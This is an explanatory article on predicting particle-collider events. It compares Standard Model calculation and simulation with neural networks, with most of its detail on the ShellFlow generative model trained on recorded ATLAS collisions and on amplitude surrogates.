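# Predicting particle collisions with black-box neural networks, and what prediction without theory leaves out

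## How physicists and neural networks each predict a collision

Particle colliders bring beams of particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what the collisions produce. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and mostly collides protons. Physicists predict the results by calculating from the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and all their interactions except gravity, and then simulating how a detector would respond. More recently, they have also trained neural networks on recorded or simulated collisions. These networks can reproduce much of the same statistics, but no one can read what they have learned as a physical law.

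Physicists and neural networks both predict the probabilities of a collision's possible outcomes, not which outcome will occur. Two protons can collide twice at the same energy and produce a Higgs boson the first time and a spray of ordinary particles the second, and quantum theory gives only the probability of each result. An accurate prediction therefore gives how often each kind of outcome occurs over many collisions and how the energies and directions of the outgoing particles are distributed. Physicists call one recorded or simulated collision, described by the particles that came out of it, an event, and they need a great many events. The LHC collides nearly a billion protons per second, according to Radovic, Williams and colleagues in *Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics*, and a Higgs boson appears only once in every few billion collisions.

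### From the Lagrangian to a simulated event

The calculation starts from the Lagrangian of the Standard Model, a formula with a term for each kind of particle and each way particles interact. The formula has nineteen free parameters on the usual count, which treats neutrinos as massless, and physicists can determine their values only by experiment. These parameters include the masses of the quarks and of the electron and its heavier relatives, as well as the strengths of the forces.

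Given those values, physicists compute a scattering amplitude, a complex number for one transition, such as two gluons (the carriers of the strong force) with given momenta turning into a Higgs boson. The squared size of the amplitude is proportional to the probability of the transition. Almost no amplitude can be calculated exactly, so theorists expand it in powers of the force's strength and keep the first few terms. The strong force, described by quantum chromodynamics (QCD), has a strength of about 0.1 at LHC energies, roughly ten times that of electromagnetism, so most of the effort goes into QCD corrections. Software has computed the second term automatically since about 2010, but no program yet does the same for the third term in general (Reuter, 2025, *Monte Carlo Event Generators*).

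The terms left out can matter a good deal. In *Measurements of the Higgs boson production, fiducial and differential cross-sections*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) compared its Higgs data with simulated events from two programs. (ATLAS and CMS are the two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC.) It first multiplied the simulated rates for Higgs production from gluons by 1.1 for one program and 1.5 for the other, to match a separate calculation carried to the fourth term. The simulated events therefore kept the shapes of the programs' distributions but used the total rate from the longer calculation.

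The cross section measures how likely a given outcome is. It has units of area, as if each proton were a target of a certain size. To calculate it, physicists multiply the squared amplitude by a factor for the incoming beams and sum over every combination of outgoing momenta that conserves energy and momentum. For n outgoing particles, this sum is an integral in 3n − 4 dimensions, because each particle has three momentum components and the conservation laws impose four conditions. The integral has eight dimensions for four particles and 26 for ten. Textbook methods of numerical integration become impractical with so many dimensions, so event generators use random sampling instead, which is why physicists also call these programs Monte Carlo programs.

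The program picks random points in the space of momenta and averages the integrand over them. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of points. Each point is also a candidate event, with a weight proportional to its probability. The program keeps each candidate with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The events it keeps occur with the frequencies the theory predicts, so a file of simulated events looks like a file of real ones.

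So far the colliding particles have been quarks and gluons, while the LHC collides protons, which are bound bundles of them. Physicists call the constituents partons. The bridge between the two is the factorisation formula, which *Phenomenological aspects of new physics at high energy hadron colliders* (2011) bases on the assumption that the internal physics of the proton separates from the short, violent collision of two partons:

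σ(pp → X) = Σᵢⱼ ∫dx₁ ∫dx₂ fᵢ(x₁, μ) fⱼ(x₂, μ) σ̂ᵢⱼ(x₁x₂s, μ)

On the left, σ(pp → X) is the cross section for two protons to produce the outcome X. The indices i and j run over the kinds of parton each proton can contribute, which are the gluon, five kinds of quark and their antiquarks. The variables x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of their protons' momentum that the two partons carry. The function fᵢ(x₁, μ) is a parton distribution, the density of partons of kind i at the fraction x₁, and fⱼ is its counterpart for the other proton. The partonic cross section σ̂ᵢⱼ is the one that comes from the amplitude. It depends on x₁x₂s, the square of the energy available to the two partons, where s is the square of the total energy of the two protons.

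The scale μ marks the boundary between what counts as the inside of the proton and what counts as the collision. Fuller versions of the formula have another scale, at which physicists evaluate the strength of the strong force. An exact calculation would give the same answer for every μ, but the answer from a series cut short depends on μ. Physicists therefore double and halve the scales and treat the change in the answer as an estimate of the terms they left out.

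Higgs production gives a rough example of how the formula works. A Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts, a little more than the mass of a proton). To make one from protons colliding at 13,000 GeV, two partons with equal shares must each carry about 1 per cent of their proton's momentum (x = 0.01). The Higgs rate therefore depends heavily on how many gluons a proton holds at around that value of x. No one can yet calculate that number from the Lagrangian with the precision the LHC needs. QCD determines how the parton distributions change with μ, but physicists obtain their shapes by fitting data from the electron–proton collider HERA and from the LHC. Reuter counts the errors of these fits among the largest uncertainties in many LHC measurements.

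The partons that leave the collision radiate further gluons and quarks, as many as a hundred. Full amplitudes become unmanageable at 15 to 20 particles, so the generator switches to a parton shower, an approximation derived from QCD. When a gluon is emitted with low energy or nearly parallel to its parent, the amplitude is approximately the amplitude without that gluon times a simple factor. The program uses this factor to compute the probability that a parton radiates nothing between one energy scale and a lower one, draws a random number to decide whether it radiates, and repeats the procedure on the products.

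The derivation stops at hadronisation, when the strong force binds quarks and gluons into composite particles called hadrons. The expansion in powers of the force's strength no longer works at these low energies, and Reuter writes that no microscopic description of this step from first principles exists. Generators use one of two models instead. In the Lund string model, a field stretches like a rubber band between separating quarks and snaps, and a new quark and antiquark appear at each break. Strange quarks appear about 0.3 times as often as up or down quarks. The model has roughly one free parameter for every known hadron, and physicists tune the parameters until the simulation agrees with data. The cluster model groups neighbouring partons into clumps that then decay. *Introduction to parton-shower event generators* (2014) identifies the simulation of further parton collisions within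 the same pair of protons as another source of free parameters. Generators also rely on measurement for hadron decays, which they read from a catalogue of about 200 short-lived particles and thousands of decay channels.

Physicists next simulate the detector with a program called Geant, which tracks every simulated particle through the magnets, silicon and metal and calculates the signals it would leave. ATLAS adds other, uninteresting collisions to each simulated one, because many pairs of protons collide each time two bunches cross, about 57 on average in 2024. Its physicists then correct the simulation with factors that they measure in real data.

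Last, reconstruction software turns signals from roughly 100 million detector elements back into a list of electrons, muons, photons and jets, which are narrow sprays of hadrons. The same software processes real and simulated signals, and it has some physics built in, so even a recorded event is already an interpretation of electrical signals. AIhub's *#AAAI2026 invited talk* (2026) summarises a talk in which the physicist Daniel Whiteson pointed out that tracking programs assume a charged particle moves along a helix, as it should in a magnetic field, so a particle on any other path could go unnoticed in the data.

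Physicists can calculate the chain one stage at a time because the probabilities of the stages multiply, an approximation that *How-to* (2014), a tutorial on writing event generators, describes as well motivated. Once experiment has supplied the free parameters, the amplitude and the partonic cross section follow from the Lagrangian, and the shower follows from it approximately, but parton distributions, hadronisation settings and detector corrections come from fits. *Monte Carlo Generators*, a set of lectures from Lund University, even calls the structure of events "not predictable from first principles". So physicists, like neural networks, rely on fitting to data, but they derive some stages from theory and carry each fitted number over from one process to another. The gluon distribution that enters the Higgs rate also enters the rate for pairs of top quarks, so a wrong value would show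 up in both.

### Counting Higgs bosons

The expected number of events of a given kind is a product of four factors:

N = σ × L × B × ε

Here σ is the cross section and L is the integrated luminosity, a measure of how many collisions the machine has produced. B is the branching fraction, the share of the particles that decay in the way under study, and ε is the efficiency, the share of those decays that the detector records and the selection keeps. Physicists quote σ in picobarns (1 pb = 10⁻³⁶ cm²) and L in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹). One inverse femtobarn yields a thousand events for each picobarn of cross section.

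A Higgs boson can decay through two Z bosons, the heavy neutral carriers of the weak force, into four leptons (here, electrons or muons). The decay is rare but very clean. *Higgs boson production cross-section measurements and their EFT interpretation* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) lists the predicted cross sections for seven ways of making a Higgs boson at 13 TeV (13,000 GeV). The fusion of two gluons contributes 48.6 pb of the 55.7 pb total. Multiplying this total by the size of the data set, 139 fb⁻¹, gives about 7.7 million Higgs bosons. The predicted branching fraction to four leptons is 1.24 in 10,000, so about 960 of them should decay this way.

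The analysis misses most of those 960 events. Some leptons fly down the beam pipe, some have too little energy, and some fail the tests that separate them from lookalikes. Among Higgs bosons that do not travel too close to the beam line, the selection keeps about 33 per cent of decays to four muons but only 16 per cent of decays to four electrons. A companion analysis of the same data, *Measurements of the Higgs boson inclusive and differential fiducial cross sections* (2020), gives an expected 206 ± 13 Higgs events after selection, or about 21 per cent of the 960.

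The selection also uses the invariant mass of the four leptons. In units where the speed of light is 1, its square is the square of their total energy minus the square of their total momentum. If the four leptons came from one decay, their invariant mass equals the mass of the parent particle. Higgs decays therefore cluster near 125 GeV, while pairs of Z bosons made without a Higgs spread smoothly across the same region. Between 115 and 130 GeV, ATLAS observed 310 events, and the companion analysis predicted 315 ± 14. The prediction included 96 of these Z pairs and 12 events from other sources, with Higgs decays making up the rest.

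Random variation alone would move a count of 315 by about 18 either way, so the agreement is as close as could be expected. It is looser in the separate channels. ATLAS found 96 events against 82 expected in one of the two mixed electron–muon channels, and 42 against 53 in the four-electron channel. Both gaps are about one and a half times the expected random variation, which is not unusual among four channels. Agreement was similar in a newer analysis from 2026, at 13.6 TeV. The ATLAS Collaboration observed 360 events against 352 ± 32 expected, and measured a total Higgs cross section of 59.3 ± 5.7 pb against a prediction of 59.9 ± 3.0 pb.

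This count is a favourable case for theory because leptons do not interact through the strong force, so the prediction depends little on hadronisation models. But it still depends partly on measurement. ATLAS has to measure the luminosity, which it did to within 1.7 per cent for the 13 TeV data. And when its physicists converted the 13.6 TeV count into a cross section, they used the data on either side of the peak to set the size of the main background, which came out at 0.94 ± 0.08 of the simulated value.

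### What a neural network does instead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the momenta of the particles in an event, and gives out another list. Between the two lie layers, each of which carries out the same simple operation:

h = φ(Wx + b)

The layer multiplies its input x by a table of parameters W, adds a list of parameters b, and passes each resulting number through a fixed curve φ, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Although a single layer can do little, many layers in a row can approximate almost any smooth relation between input and output if someone finds suitable values for W and b.

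Training is the search for those values. The parameters start out random. A loss function condenses into one number how far the outputs on a batch of examples lie from the desired ones. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change of all the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and the training program takes a small step that way:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the parameters, L is the loss (no longer the luminosity), ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. The program repeats this update with batch after batch until the loss stops falling. No person chooses the value of a parameter or decides what it should represent.

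Particle physicists have used such networks since the 1990s, mostly to sort events. For its 2020 four-lepton analysis, ATLAS trained networks on simulated events whose true origins were known. The networks then estimated the probability that a new event came from gluon fusion, from another way of making a Higgs boson, or from background. Such classifiers work within the theoretical chain and do not forecast events themselves.

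Forecasting requires a generative model, a network trained to produce new samples that follow the distribution of its training data. An event generator does the same job, but it draws events from probabilities that someone calculated, while a generative model draws them from a distribution it has learned from examples. One current method is flow matching. In its simplest form, the training program mixes a real event x₁ with a list of random numbers x₀ in some proportion t, giving the point (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. The network receives this point and t, and is trained to output x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the event. Mixtures of many different pairs fall in the same region, so the network learns an average direction there. After training, one starts from fresh random numbers and follows the network's directions in small steps until the numbers form a new event that could plausibly have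 been in the data.

In *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, Kato and colleagues (2026) trained ShellFlow, for example, on recorded collisions alone, whereas most other models of complete events learned from simulation. The follow-up paper *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes ShellFlow as a transformer, a type of network that computes the numbers for each particle using those of all the others, with six blocks of layers. It uses a version of flow matching for curved spaces, because a particle's direction is a point on a sphere, and takes 200 steps to turn noise into an event. The user specifies which particles the event contains, so the model does not have to predict them. Machine-learning researchers call such input conditioning. ShellFlow supplies the particles' energies and directions, but not the σ or the N of the Higgs count.

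The network has about three million parameters, compared with nineteen in the Standard Model. The main difficulty is that a single network parameter means nothing by itself, not that there are so many, since hadronisation models have plenty too. In the Lagrangian, the mass of the electron appears in a known term and has the same value in every calculation. In a simple network, the units in a layer of 128 can be shuffled, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, in more than 10²¹⁵ ways. Shuffling them typically moves nearly all the layer's parameters to new positions but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A second training run from another random start will also end at different values while producing much the same events. Whatever the network has learned about the Z boson lies in the combined effect of many parameters, so it can't be read from any one of them.

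People call a model like this a black box even when its contents aren't hidden. Someone with the file can print every parameter and trace every multiplication, and still not know why the network predicts a peak at 91 GeV, the mass of the Z boson, or whether it would put the peak in the right place if the mass were different.

### Two questions to keep apart

Physicists can test whether a network matches the theory's forecasts by generating events with it, filling the same histograms as for real or simulated data, and checking whether they agree within the uncertainties. A network might pass this test for some distributions and fail it for others. The Higgs count gives an idea of the standard to meet, with an uncertainty of about 5 per cent on the predicted cross section and about 10 per cent on the measured one. The uncertainties are far smaller for more common processes.

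Histograms can't settle whether a match would be enough, because that depends on what physicists want a theory for. In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) takes the aim of physics to be explaining the natural world and describes its theories as compact statements about how the world should behave. On that view, a file of three million numbers would not be enough however good the events it produces, and Smidt holds that making sense of what networks learn "requires added structure and interpretation". But Smidt also observes that compact laws alone do not give physicists intuition either, since physicists need approximations and simplified models to see what a law implies.

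The answer may also differ between parts of the chain. Physicists already train networks to replace single parts, including hadronisation. Reuter finds that work computationally interesting but leaves open whether it can ever improve the conceptual understanding of the strong force at low energy. Physicists have no derivation of hadronisation, so a network there would replace one fit to data with another, losing only the string model's picture of a snapping band. But they can derive the amplitude from a few lines of mathematics, and a network in its place would replace that derivation.

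## A network trained only on recorded collisions

ShellFlow performs most of this chain, including the detector stage, in one step. Kato and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen presented it in July 2026, after training it on about 780 million collisions that ATLAS had recorded. It is the most direct test so far of how well a network can match collision data without the theory.

### Earlier attempts to learn from data

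Neural networks for collision data are still usually trained on simulated events. Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, produced about three billion simulated events and kept 500 million of them to train EveNet, a model of complete events. Simulated events are convenient because physicists know which process produced each one and can make more of any kind they need. But a network that matches them has only reproduced the predictions of the theory behind the simulation.

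*A Data-driven Event Generator for Hadron Colliders using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Network* (Choi and Lim, 2021) also depends on simulation, despite its title. Its training sample was about 70,000 simulated collisions with two photons and two jets from bottom quarks, which Choi and Lim call "a proxy for the real data". One network turns random numbers into events, and a second learns to tell those events from the training sample. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer tell generated events from training events. Choi and Lim's first version produced more events in some directions around the beam than in others, although the training events had no preferred direction. Using ten discriminating networks instead of one fixed this. The distributions were still too smooth, so Choi and Lim reweighted the generated events with a separate algorithm that compared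 24 quantities with the training sample. Their work shows that the method could in principle run on recorded data, but they did not try it.

Two other groups did use recorded collisions, for more limited purposes. Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training strategy using real particle collision data for event classification*, first trained a network on CMS events, then taught it to sort simulated ones, but did not use it to generate events. Amram, Anzalone and colleagues (2024), in *Aspen Open Jets*, assembled 178 million jets from CMS data recorded in 2016. Their model, OmniJet-α, represents each particle in a jet by one of 8,192 code numbers and predicts the next code from the previous ones, as a language model predicts the next word.

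Amram and colleagues then retrained the model on simulated jets and compared it with a copy that had not been trained on recorded jets. For jets from top quarks, the pre-trained model reproduced the peak at the top mass after 10,000 simulated examples, while the copy needed about ten times as many. The advantage disappeared above a million examples, and the pre-trained model did slightly worse on some distributions. Pre-training on recorded data therefore reduced the number of simulated examples needed for a task that simulation still defined. A single jet is also only part of an event, so a model of jets can't show whether two muons have the right combined mass. Kato and colleagues know of no earlier model that generates complete events of all kinds after training on recorded data alone.

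### What ShellFlow receives and what it generates

The training data come from a public release of ATLAS collisions at 13 TeV, recorded in 2015 and 2016. Kato and colleagues combined two selections from it, one of events with two to four leptons and the other of events with at least one lepton and more than 30 GeV of missing transverse momentum. Missing transverse momentum is the sideways momentum needed to balance the visible particles, and it often means that a neutrino has escaped. They dropped duplicates and every event with more than eight reconstructed particles, and held back 5 per cent of the rest, about 41 million events, for testing. Thirty passes through the training data took about 61 hours on eight graphics processors.

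ShellFlow is conditioned on each particle's type and charge, the missing transverse momentum, and measurements such as how much other activity surrounds a lepton and how much a jet looks like the product of a bottom quark. It generates the particles' energies and directions, along with the masses of jets and of tau leptons that decay to hadrons. It treats a jet as one particle and, unlike an event generator, does not predict the dozens of hadrons inside it. In the tests, Kato and colleagues took the conditioning inputs from the held-back events, so every real event had a generated partner with the same particles.

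### From noise to an event

In the flow matching that the previous section described, t acts as a time that runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded event). The mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ then moves along a straight line at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀, which the network has to predict. The loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = E ‖u_θ(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here u_θ is the network's output, θ its parameters, and E the average over many draws of x₀, x₁ and t. ShellFlow uses a variant of this loss that grows more slowly for large errors, so a few extreme events can't dominate the training.

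A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean, so where many such lines cross, the best possible network gives their average velocity. This is enough to reproduce the whole distribution, because the amount of probability that flows past a point depends only on the average velocity there. Random points that follow the average velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore end up distributed like the data. This method doesn't require calculating how probable an event is, which is the step that needs the Lagrangian in an ordinary generator.

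Each of the 200 steps from fresh noise to a new event is the same update:

x ← x + u_θ(x, t)/200

After each update, t grows by 1/200.

This procedure could produce impossible particles if it were applied to raw energies and momenta. In relativity, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy E² = |p|² + m² (with the speed of light set to 1), and a particle that obeys this relation is said to be on its mass shell. Kato and colleagues chose coordinates that enforce the relation. For electrons, muons and photons, the network generates only the logarithm of the energy and a direction, and the program calculates the magnitude of the momentum from the energy and the known mass. Jets have no fixed mass, so the network generates a mass m and a number χ, from which the program computes E = m cosh χ and |p| = m sinh χ. Since cosh²χ − sinh²χ = 1, the relation holds for any m and χ the network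 generates.

Between two directions, a straight line would cut through the inside of the sphere. The path from a random direction n₀ to the real one n₁ follows a great circle instead:

nₜ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) n₀ + sin(tΩ) n₁] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two. The random directions cover the sphere evenly, so the generated particles spread evenly around the beam without the extra networks that Choi and Lim needed.

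A harder problem is that noise destroys the features physicists care about most. For two particles of negligible mass, the invariant mass follows from m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ), where θ is now the angle between them. Two 45.6 GeV muons flying in opposite directions therefore have an invariant mass of 91.2 GeV, the mass of the Z. Small errors in energy or angle shift this value. At t = 0.99, when the mixture is still 99 per cent real event, the narrowest peaks in the mass spectrum have already disappeared into the background. Most training examples therefore contain no visible trace of them.

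Kato and colleagues added a second loss to compensate. During training, a separate set of outputs predicts where the particles are heading, and the program compares the masses of all pairs, triplets and quadruplets with those in the real event. It gives each combination a weight that depends on r, the ratio of generated to real events at that mass:

w = 1 / (⅔r⁵ + ⅓)

The weight rises to about 1.8 at masses where the model makes 20 per cent too few events, and falls to 0.5 where it makes 20 per cent too many. The program does not use these extra outputs when it generates events, but they share nearly all their layers with the main outputs, so the correction affects both.

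### What the generated events get right

Kato and colleagues ran a closure test, in which they put generated and real events through the same analysis and compared the results. Their central result is the invariant mass spectrum of lepton pairs. In real data this spectrum falls smoothly from below 1 GeV to above 1,000 GeV, apart from a few resonances (peaks from short-lived particles). The most prominent are the J/ψ at 3.10 GeV (a charm quark bound to its antiquark), the Υ at 9.46 GeV (the same with bottom quarks) and the Z at 91.19 GeV. The generated spectrum has all three in about the right places, on a background of the right shape. It also shows the ψ(2S), a heavier state of the same quark pair as the J/ψ, but it merges the three lightest Υ states into one peak.

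The network also reproduces two patterns in the angles between leptons. A J/ψ in these data usually moves fast, so its two leptons fly close together, whereas a Z often has little momentum across the beam, so its leptons fly in opposite directions. Kato and colleagues also checked six quantities that neither loss targets directly, including the angular distance between two leptons and the sum of all transverse momenta. In each case, real and generated events agreed within the statistical precision of the test sample.

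The best evidence that the network picked up more than masses comes from the weak mixing angle θ_w, a Standard Model parameter that governs how the Z couples to each kind of particle. When a quark and an antiquark turn into a muon pair, the rate depends on the angle θ between the negative muon and the quark, to a first approximation, as

A₀(1 + cos²θ) + A₁cos θ

A₀ and A₁ depend on the mass of the pair and on sin²θ_w. The first term is the same forwards and backwards, while the second favours one side. If F muons go forwards and B go backwards, integrating the formula over each half gives (F − B)/(F + B) = 3A₁/(8A₀). Physicists measure this asymmetry at different masses and find the value of sin²θ_w that best fits the measurements.

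Swapping the charges of the two muons would turn a forward event into a backward one but leave their invariant mass unchanged, so the network can't have learned this asymmetry from the second loss. Yet the fit to muon pairs gave 0.23690 ± 0.00084 for real events and 0.23657 ± 0.00082 for generated ones. For electron pairs, it gave 0.23792 ± 0.00103 and 0.23627 ± 0.00092. The differences are 0.3 and 1.2 times their uncertainties.

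The network supplies the asymmetry, but theory is still needed to turn it into a value for the angle. The value 0.237 comes from fitting a Standard Model formula to the generated events. All four fits lie well above the accepted value of 0.23122 because Kato and colleagues used only the first term of the theoretical calculation in their fitting formula. This distorts both samples in the same way, so the comparison between them still holds.

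For the heaviest particles, Kato and colleagues selected events that looked like a pair of top quarks, with one lepton, missing momentum and at least four jets. In such a pair, one top decays entirely into jets and the other into a jet, a lepton and a neutrino. They reconstructed the neutrino's momentum from the missing momentum and the known mass of the W, the charged counterpart of the Z. They measured the Z in a separate sample of lepton pairs. The table gives the fitted peak positions in GeV. The uncertainties on the generated peaks combine the fit uncertainty with the variation between five generated samples.

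| Peak | Real events | Generated events | Accepted mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, from three jets | 165.1 ± 1.2 | 167.5 ± 4.3 | 172.76 |
| Top, with lepton and neutrino | 166.9 ± 1.3 | 166.8 ± 2.5 | 172.76 |
| W, from two jets | 80.0 ± 0.4 | 77.3 ± 3.9 | 80.38 |
| Z, from two leptons | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 91.19 |

The simplified reconstruction puts the top peaks below the accepted mass in both samples. For the top and the W, the real and generated peaks agree within uncertainties of several GeV. Only the Z allows a precise test, and its generated peak is lower than the real one by more than twice the combined uncertainty. *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, the same group's November 2026 follow-up, found the same shift with a different fit to muon pairs, which put the Z at 90.57 GeV in generated events and 90.98 GeV in real ones.

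That is an error of 0.45 per cent, too small to see in most plots but large by the standards of the experiment. The ATLAS Collaboration (2022), in *Studies of the muon momentum calibration and performance of the ATLAS detector*, determined the momentum scale of muons from Z decays to within 0.05 per cent, about a ninth of that error.

### Where they go wrong

The generated peaks are in roughly the right places but too weak when jets are involved. For equal numbers of selected events, the core of the W peak contains 23 per cent fewer generated events than real ones, and the core of the three-jet top peak contains 9 per cent fewer. The missing events appear in the background on either side instead. Kato and colleagues could not fit the generated jet peaks freely, so they fixed the shape to that of the real peak and let only the position, height and background vary. The agreement in position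 therefore assumes a shape that the network did not produce. Only 37,730 generated events passed the top-quark selection, compared with 44,763 from the same number of real events.

The generated spectrum has no peaks for the ω and φ mesons, at 0.78 and 1.02 GeV. Noise erases these peaks first, and the energy coordinate leaves little resolution for such light particles.

The network fails more seriously on decays to four leptons, the channel used for the Higgs count in the previous section. With loose requirements, about 23,000 real events pass the selection, and the generated spectrum follows their overall shape, with a moderate excess between 150 and 200 GeV. Kato and colleagues then required every lepton to be well isolated and to come from the collision point, as ATLAS does, which left about 1,400 real events. These show a peak at 91 GeV, from Z bosons that decay to four leptons, and another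 at 125 GeV, from the Higgs, but the generated events show neither peak.

The network, trained only on recorded events, has so far missed the most important discovery in them, the Higgs boson, probably because Higgs decays of this kind are so rare. ATLAS expected 206 selected decays in a data set roughly four times as large, so the training sample probably contains around fifty among its 780 million events. Current generative networks perform poorly where events are sparse. For Z bosons produced with gluons, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) found in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* that networks trained on calculated amplitudes do far better in such regions. Kato and colleagues suggest longer training as the next step but have not tested whether it would help.

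### How much the network was told

The abstract of the ShellFlow paper states that the model learned from real collisions and was "told nothing else", apart from the mass-shell relation and the formula for invariant mass. This is right in that nobody gave the model the mass of the Z or labelled any event as a Z decay, but the inputs and the second loss supply more information than the phrase suggests.

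Whether a collision yields two muons or four jets is a large part of what the Standard Model predicts, but ShellFlow copies this from a real event as part of its input. The input also includes the missing transverse momentum, which approximately fixes the sum of the visible transverse momenta. It is therefore no great achievement that generated events balance in the transverse direction, and Kato and colleagues call that check partly arithmetic. The limit of eight particles excludes the events with the most particles, which tend to be the hardest for theory too.

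The second loss matters most for the resonances. It compares generated masses directly with real ones and strengthens the training signal wherever the model produces too few events, which in practice means at the peaks. This training pushes the model to reproduce the Z peak, and Kato and colleagues describe the peak positions as "fidelity rather than emergence claims". The training did not push the model in this way to reproduce the asymmetry used to determine the weak mixing angle, so the asymmetry is better evidence of emergence than the more striking mass spectrum.

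To measure how much the built-in physics contributes, they also trained four versions for two passes each, with and without the mass-shell coordinates and with and without the second loss. All four produced some kind of Z peak, but only the version with both produced the J/ψ and Υ peaks. The versions without the mass-shell coordinates output energy and momentum separately, and more than 99 per cent of the muons they generated violated the relation between the two, compared with 0.7 per cent when the coordinates were used.

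The 99 per cent figure comes from a severe test, which allows an error of only 0.01 GeV² in the squared mass. For a muon of 30 GeV, energy and momentum must match to about six parts in a million. The typical error was 1.45 GeV² in one version and 1.12 GeV² in the other, a mismatch of less than 0.1 per cent for the same muon. So the network had learned that energy and momentum are nearly equal, but not the exact relation between them. The difference matters for light resonances, because the errors of both muons add to the squared mass of the pair, which is only 9.6 GeV² for a J/ψ, compared with about 8,300 GeV² for a Z. The network trained for only two passes through the data, and longer training might reduce the errors. But it did not recover the relation exactly from hundreds of millions of events, even though every muon in them obeyed it.

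The follow-up paper describes two further networks of about three million parameters, trained on the same 268 million events. One has the ordinary ShellFlow design. The other, ShellGATr, has layers that respect the symmetry of special relativity, so that they treat energies and momenta consistently for observers in relative motion. Here too, the network with more physics built in resolved finer structure, since only ShellGATr separated the two lightest Υ states. The networks differ in some other details, so the symmetry may not be the whole explanation.

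The group that built the model ran all these checks. It has released the trained networks, which should make the checks easy for others to repeat. Kato and colleagues leave open whether ShellFlow has learned physics or only the correlations in its training data.

### The theory already in the data

Even a network with no physics built in would be trained on data partly shaped by theory, because experiments select and interpret events in several stages before releasing them. The first stage is the trigger, the system that selects which collisions to keep. At CMS, as Amram and colleagues describe, custom electronics make a first selection within about four microseconds, using only part of the detector. A computer cluster then reconstructs the remaining events and saves about a thousand per second. Physicists set the selection criteria according to what they expect to be interesting, such as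 energetic jets or leptons, so the network would have few examples of processes that rarely meet those criteria.

Reconstruction adds more assumptions about physics to the data. CMS combines signals from its different layers and assigns each particle to one of five categories. It weights particles by how likely they are to come from the main collision, groups them into jets by a fixed rule, and corrects the jet momentum partly with simulation. For muons, the detector measures momentum from the curve of the track, and the software computes energy from that momentum and the known muon mass. The software therefore built the mass-shell relation that the stripped-down versions of ShellFlow failed to find into the muon data.

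Calibration bears most directly on the claim about the Z. For the 2015 and 2016 data, ATLAS used simulated events to work out how detector signals translate into electron energy, then adjusted the overall scale with Z decays, according to *Electron and photon energy calibration with the ATLAS detector* (2018). *Electron and photon performance measurements with the ATLAS detector* (2019) describes the adjustment. Physicists compare the mass of electron pairs in data and in simulation, find the shift that makes the two peaks agree, and apply it to the recorded energies. The simulation contains the Z mass as an input. If the public files carry the standard calibration, the Z peak in electron pairs is at 91 GeV partly because ATLAS moved it there, and a network that reproduces its position has learned a number that physicists put into the data.

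Muons are less affected, because the ATLAS Collaboration uses Z decays to remove a bias between positive and negative muons but otherwise adjusts the simulation to match the data. Setting the scale with the Z also does not create the peak, its width or the background around it.

ShellFlow also depends on simulation through one of its inputs, a score for how likely each jet is to come from a bottom quark. ATLAS trains the classifier that produces this score on simulated jets, because a jet's true origin is known only in simulation. The top-quark test uses the score to pick out the right jets. "No simulated events" is therefore accurate for the collisions in the training set, but not for all the information the network receives about them.

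The recorded data also reflect the detector and the way events were selected. ATLAS has a gap in its muon coverage where cables and services pass through, and ShellFlow reproduces that gap. It also reproduces a lopsided distribution of missing momentum that comes from how one of the two selections was made. An event generator produces collisions without these effects, so physicists can run the same theoretical collisions through a simulation of a different detector. ShellFlow has learned the collisions, the detector and the selection as a single distribution, and physicists can't separate them using its output.

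## Networks that replace parts of the theoretical calculation

ShellFlow learned from recorded collisions, but most networks in particle physics learn from the theory's own output. Physicists run a slow calculation or simulation a limited number of times, train a network to reproduce the results, and then use the network instead. Such a network, called a surrogate, is meant to save computing time. An upgrade of the LHC, due to start around 2030, should produce ten times as many collisions, and the number of simulated collisions has to grow too. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (Godi, Kobylianskii and Gross, 2026) cites projections that simulating and reconstructing artificial events will then take more computing than processing the real data.

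### Amplitudes

The number of ways the particles can interact grows steeply with each additional outgoing particle, so the squared amplitude takes longer to compute. *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes* (Beccatini, Maltoni and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.1 milliseconds for a quark and an antiquark turning into a Z boson and three gluons, and 1.3 milliseconds with a fourth gluon. An event generator needs the squared amplitude for every candidate event, including the many it rejects. Higher terms in the expansion can take far longer to compute.

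An amplitude surrogate takes the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles and returns one number, the squared amplitude. It is trained on sets of momenta for which the ordinary program has already computed the answer. Its task is easier than ShellFlow's because the answer contains no randomness. In their work on generative amplification, Bahl and colleagues point out that a surrogate gains more statistical precision over its training data than a generative network does, because it learns a single smooth function, while the generative network must learn the amplitude, the parton distributions and the selection cuts all at once.

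Physicists usually build the symmetry of special relativity into these networks. For two particles i and j, the product of their four-momenta is

pᵢ·pⱼ = EᵢEⱼ − |pᵢ||pⱼ| cos θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. Observers in relative motion disagree about the energies and the angle but agree on the product. They also agree on the squared amplitude, so a network that receives only these products can't violate the symmetry. *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* (2025) treats this as a requirement for sufficient precision. But *Lorentz Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that the advantage depends on the amount of data. With small training sets, networks without the symmetry did better if the training included transformed copies of the events, and the symmetric networks won only with large ones.

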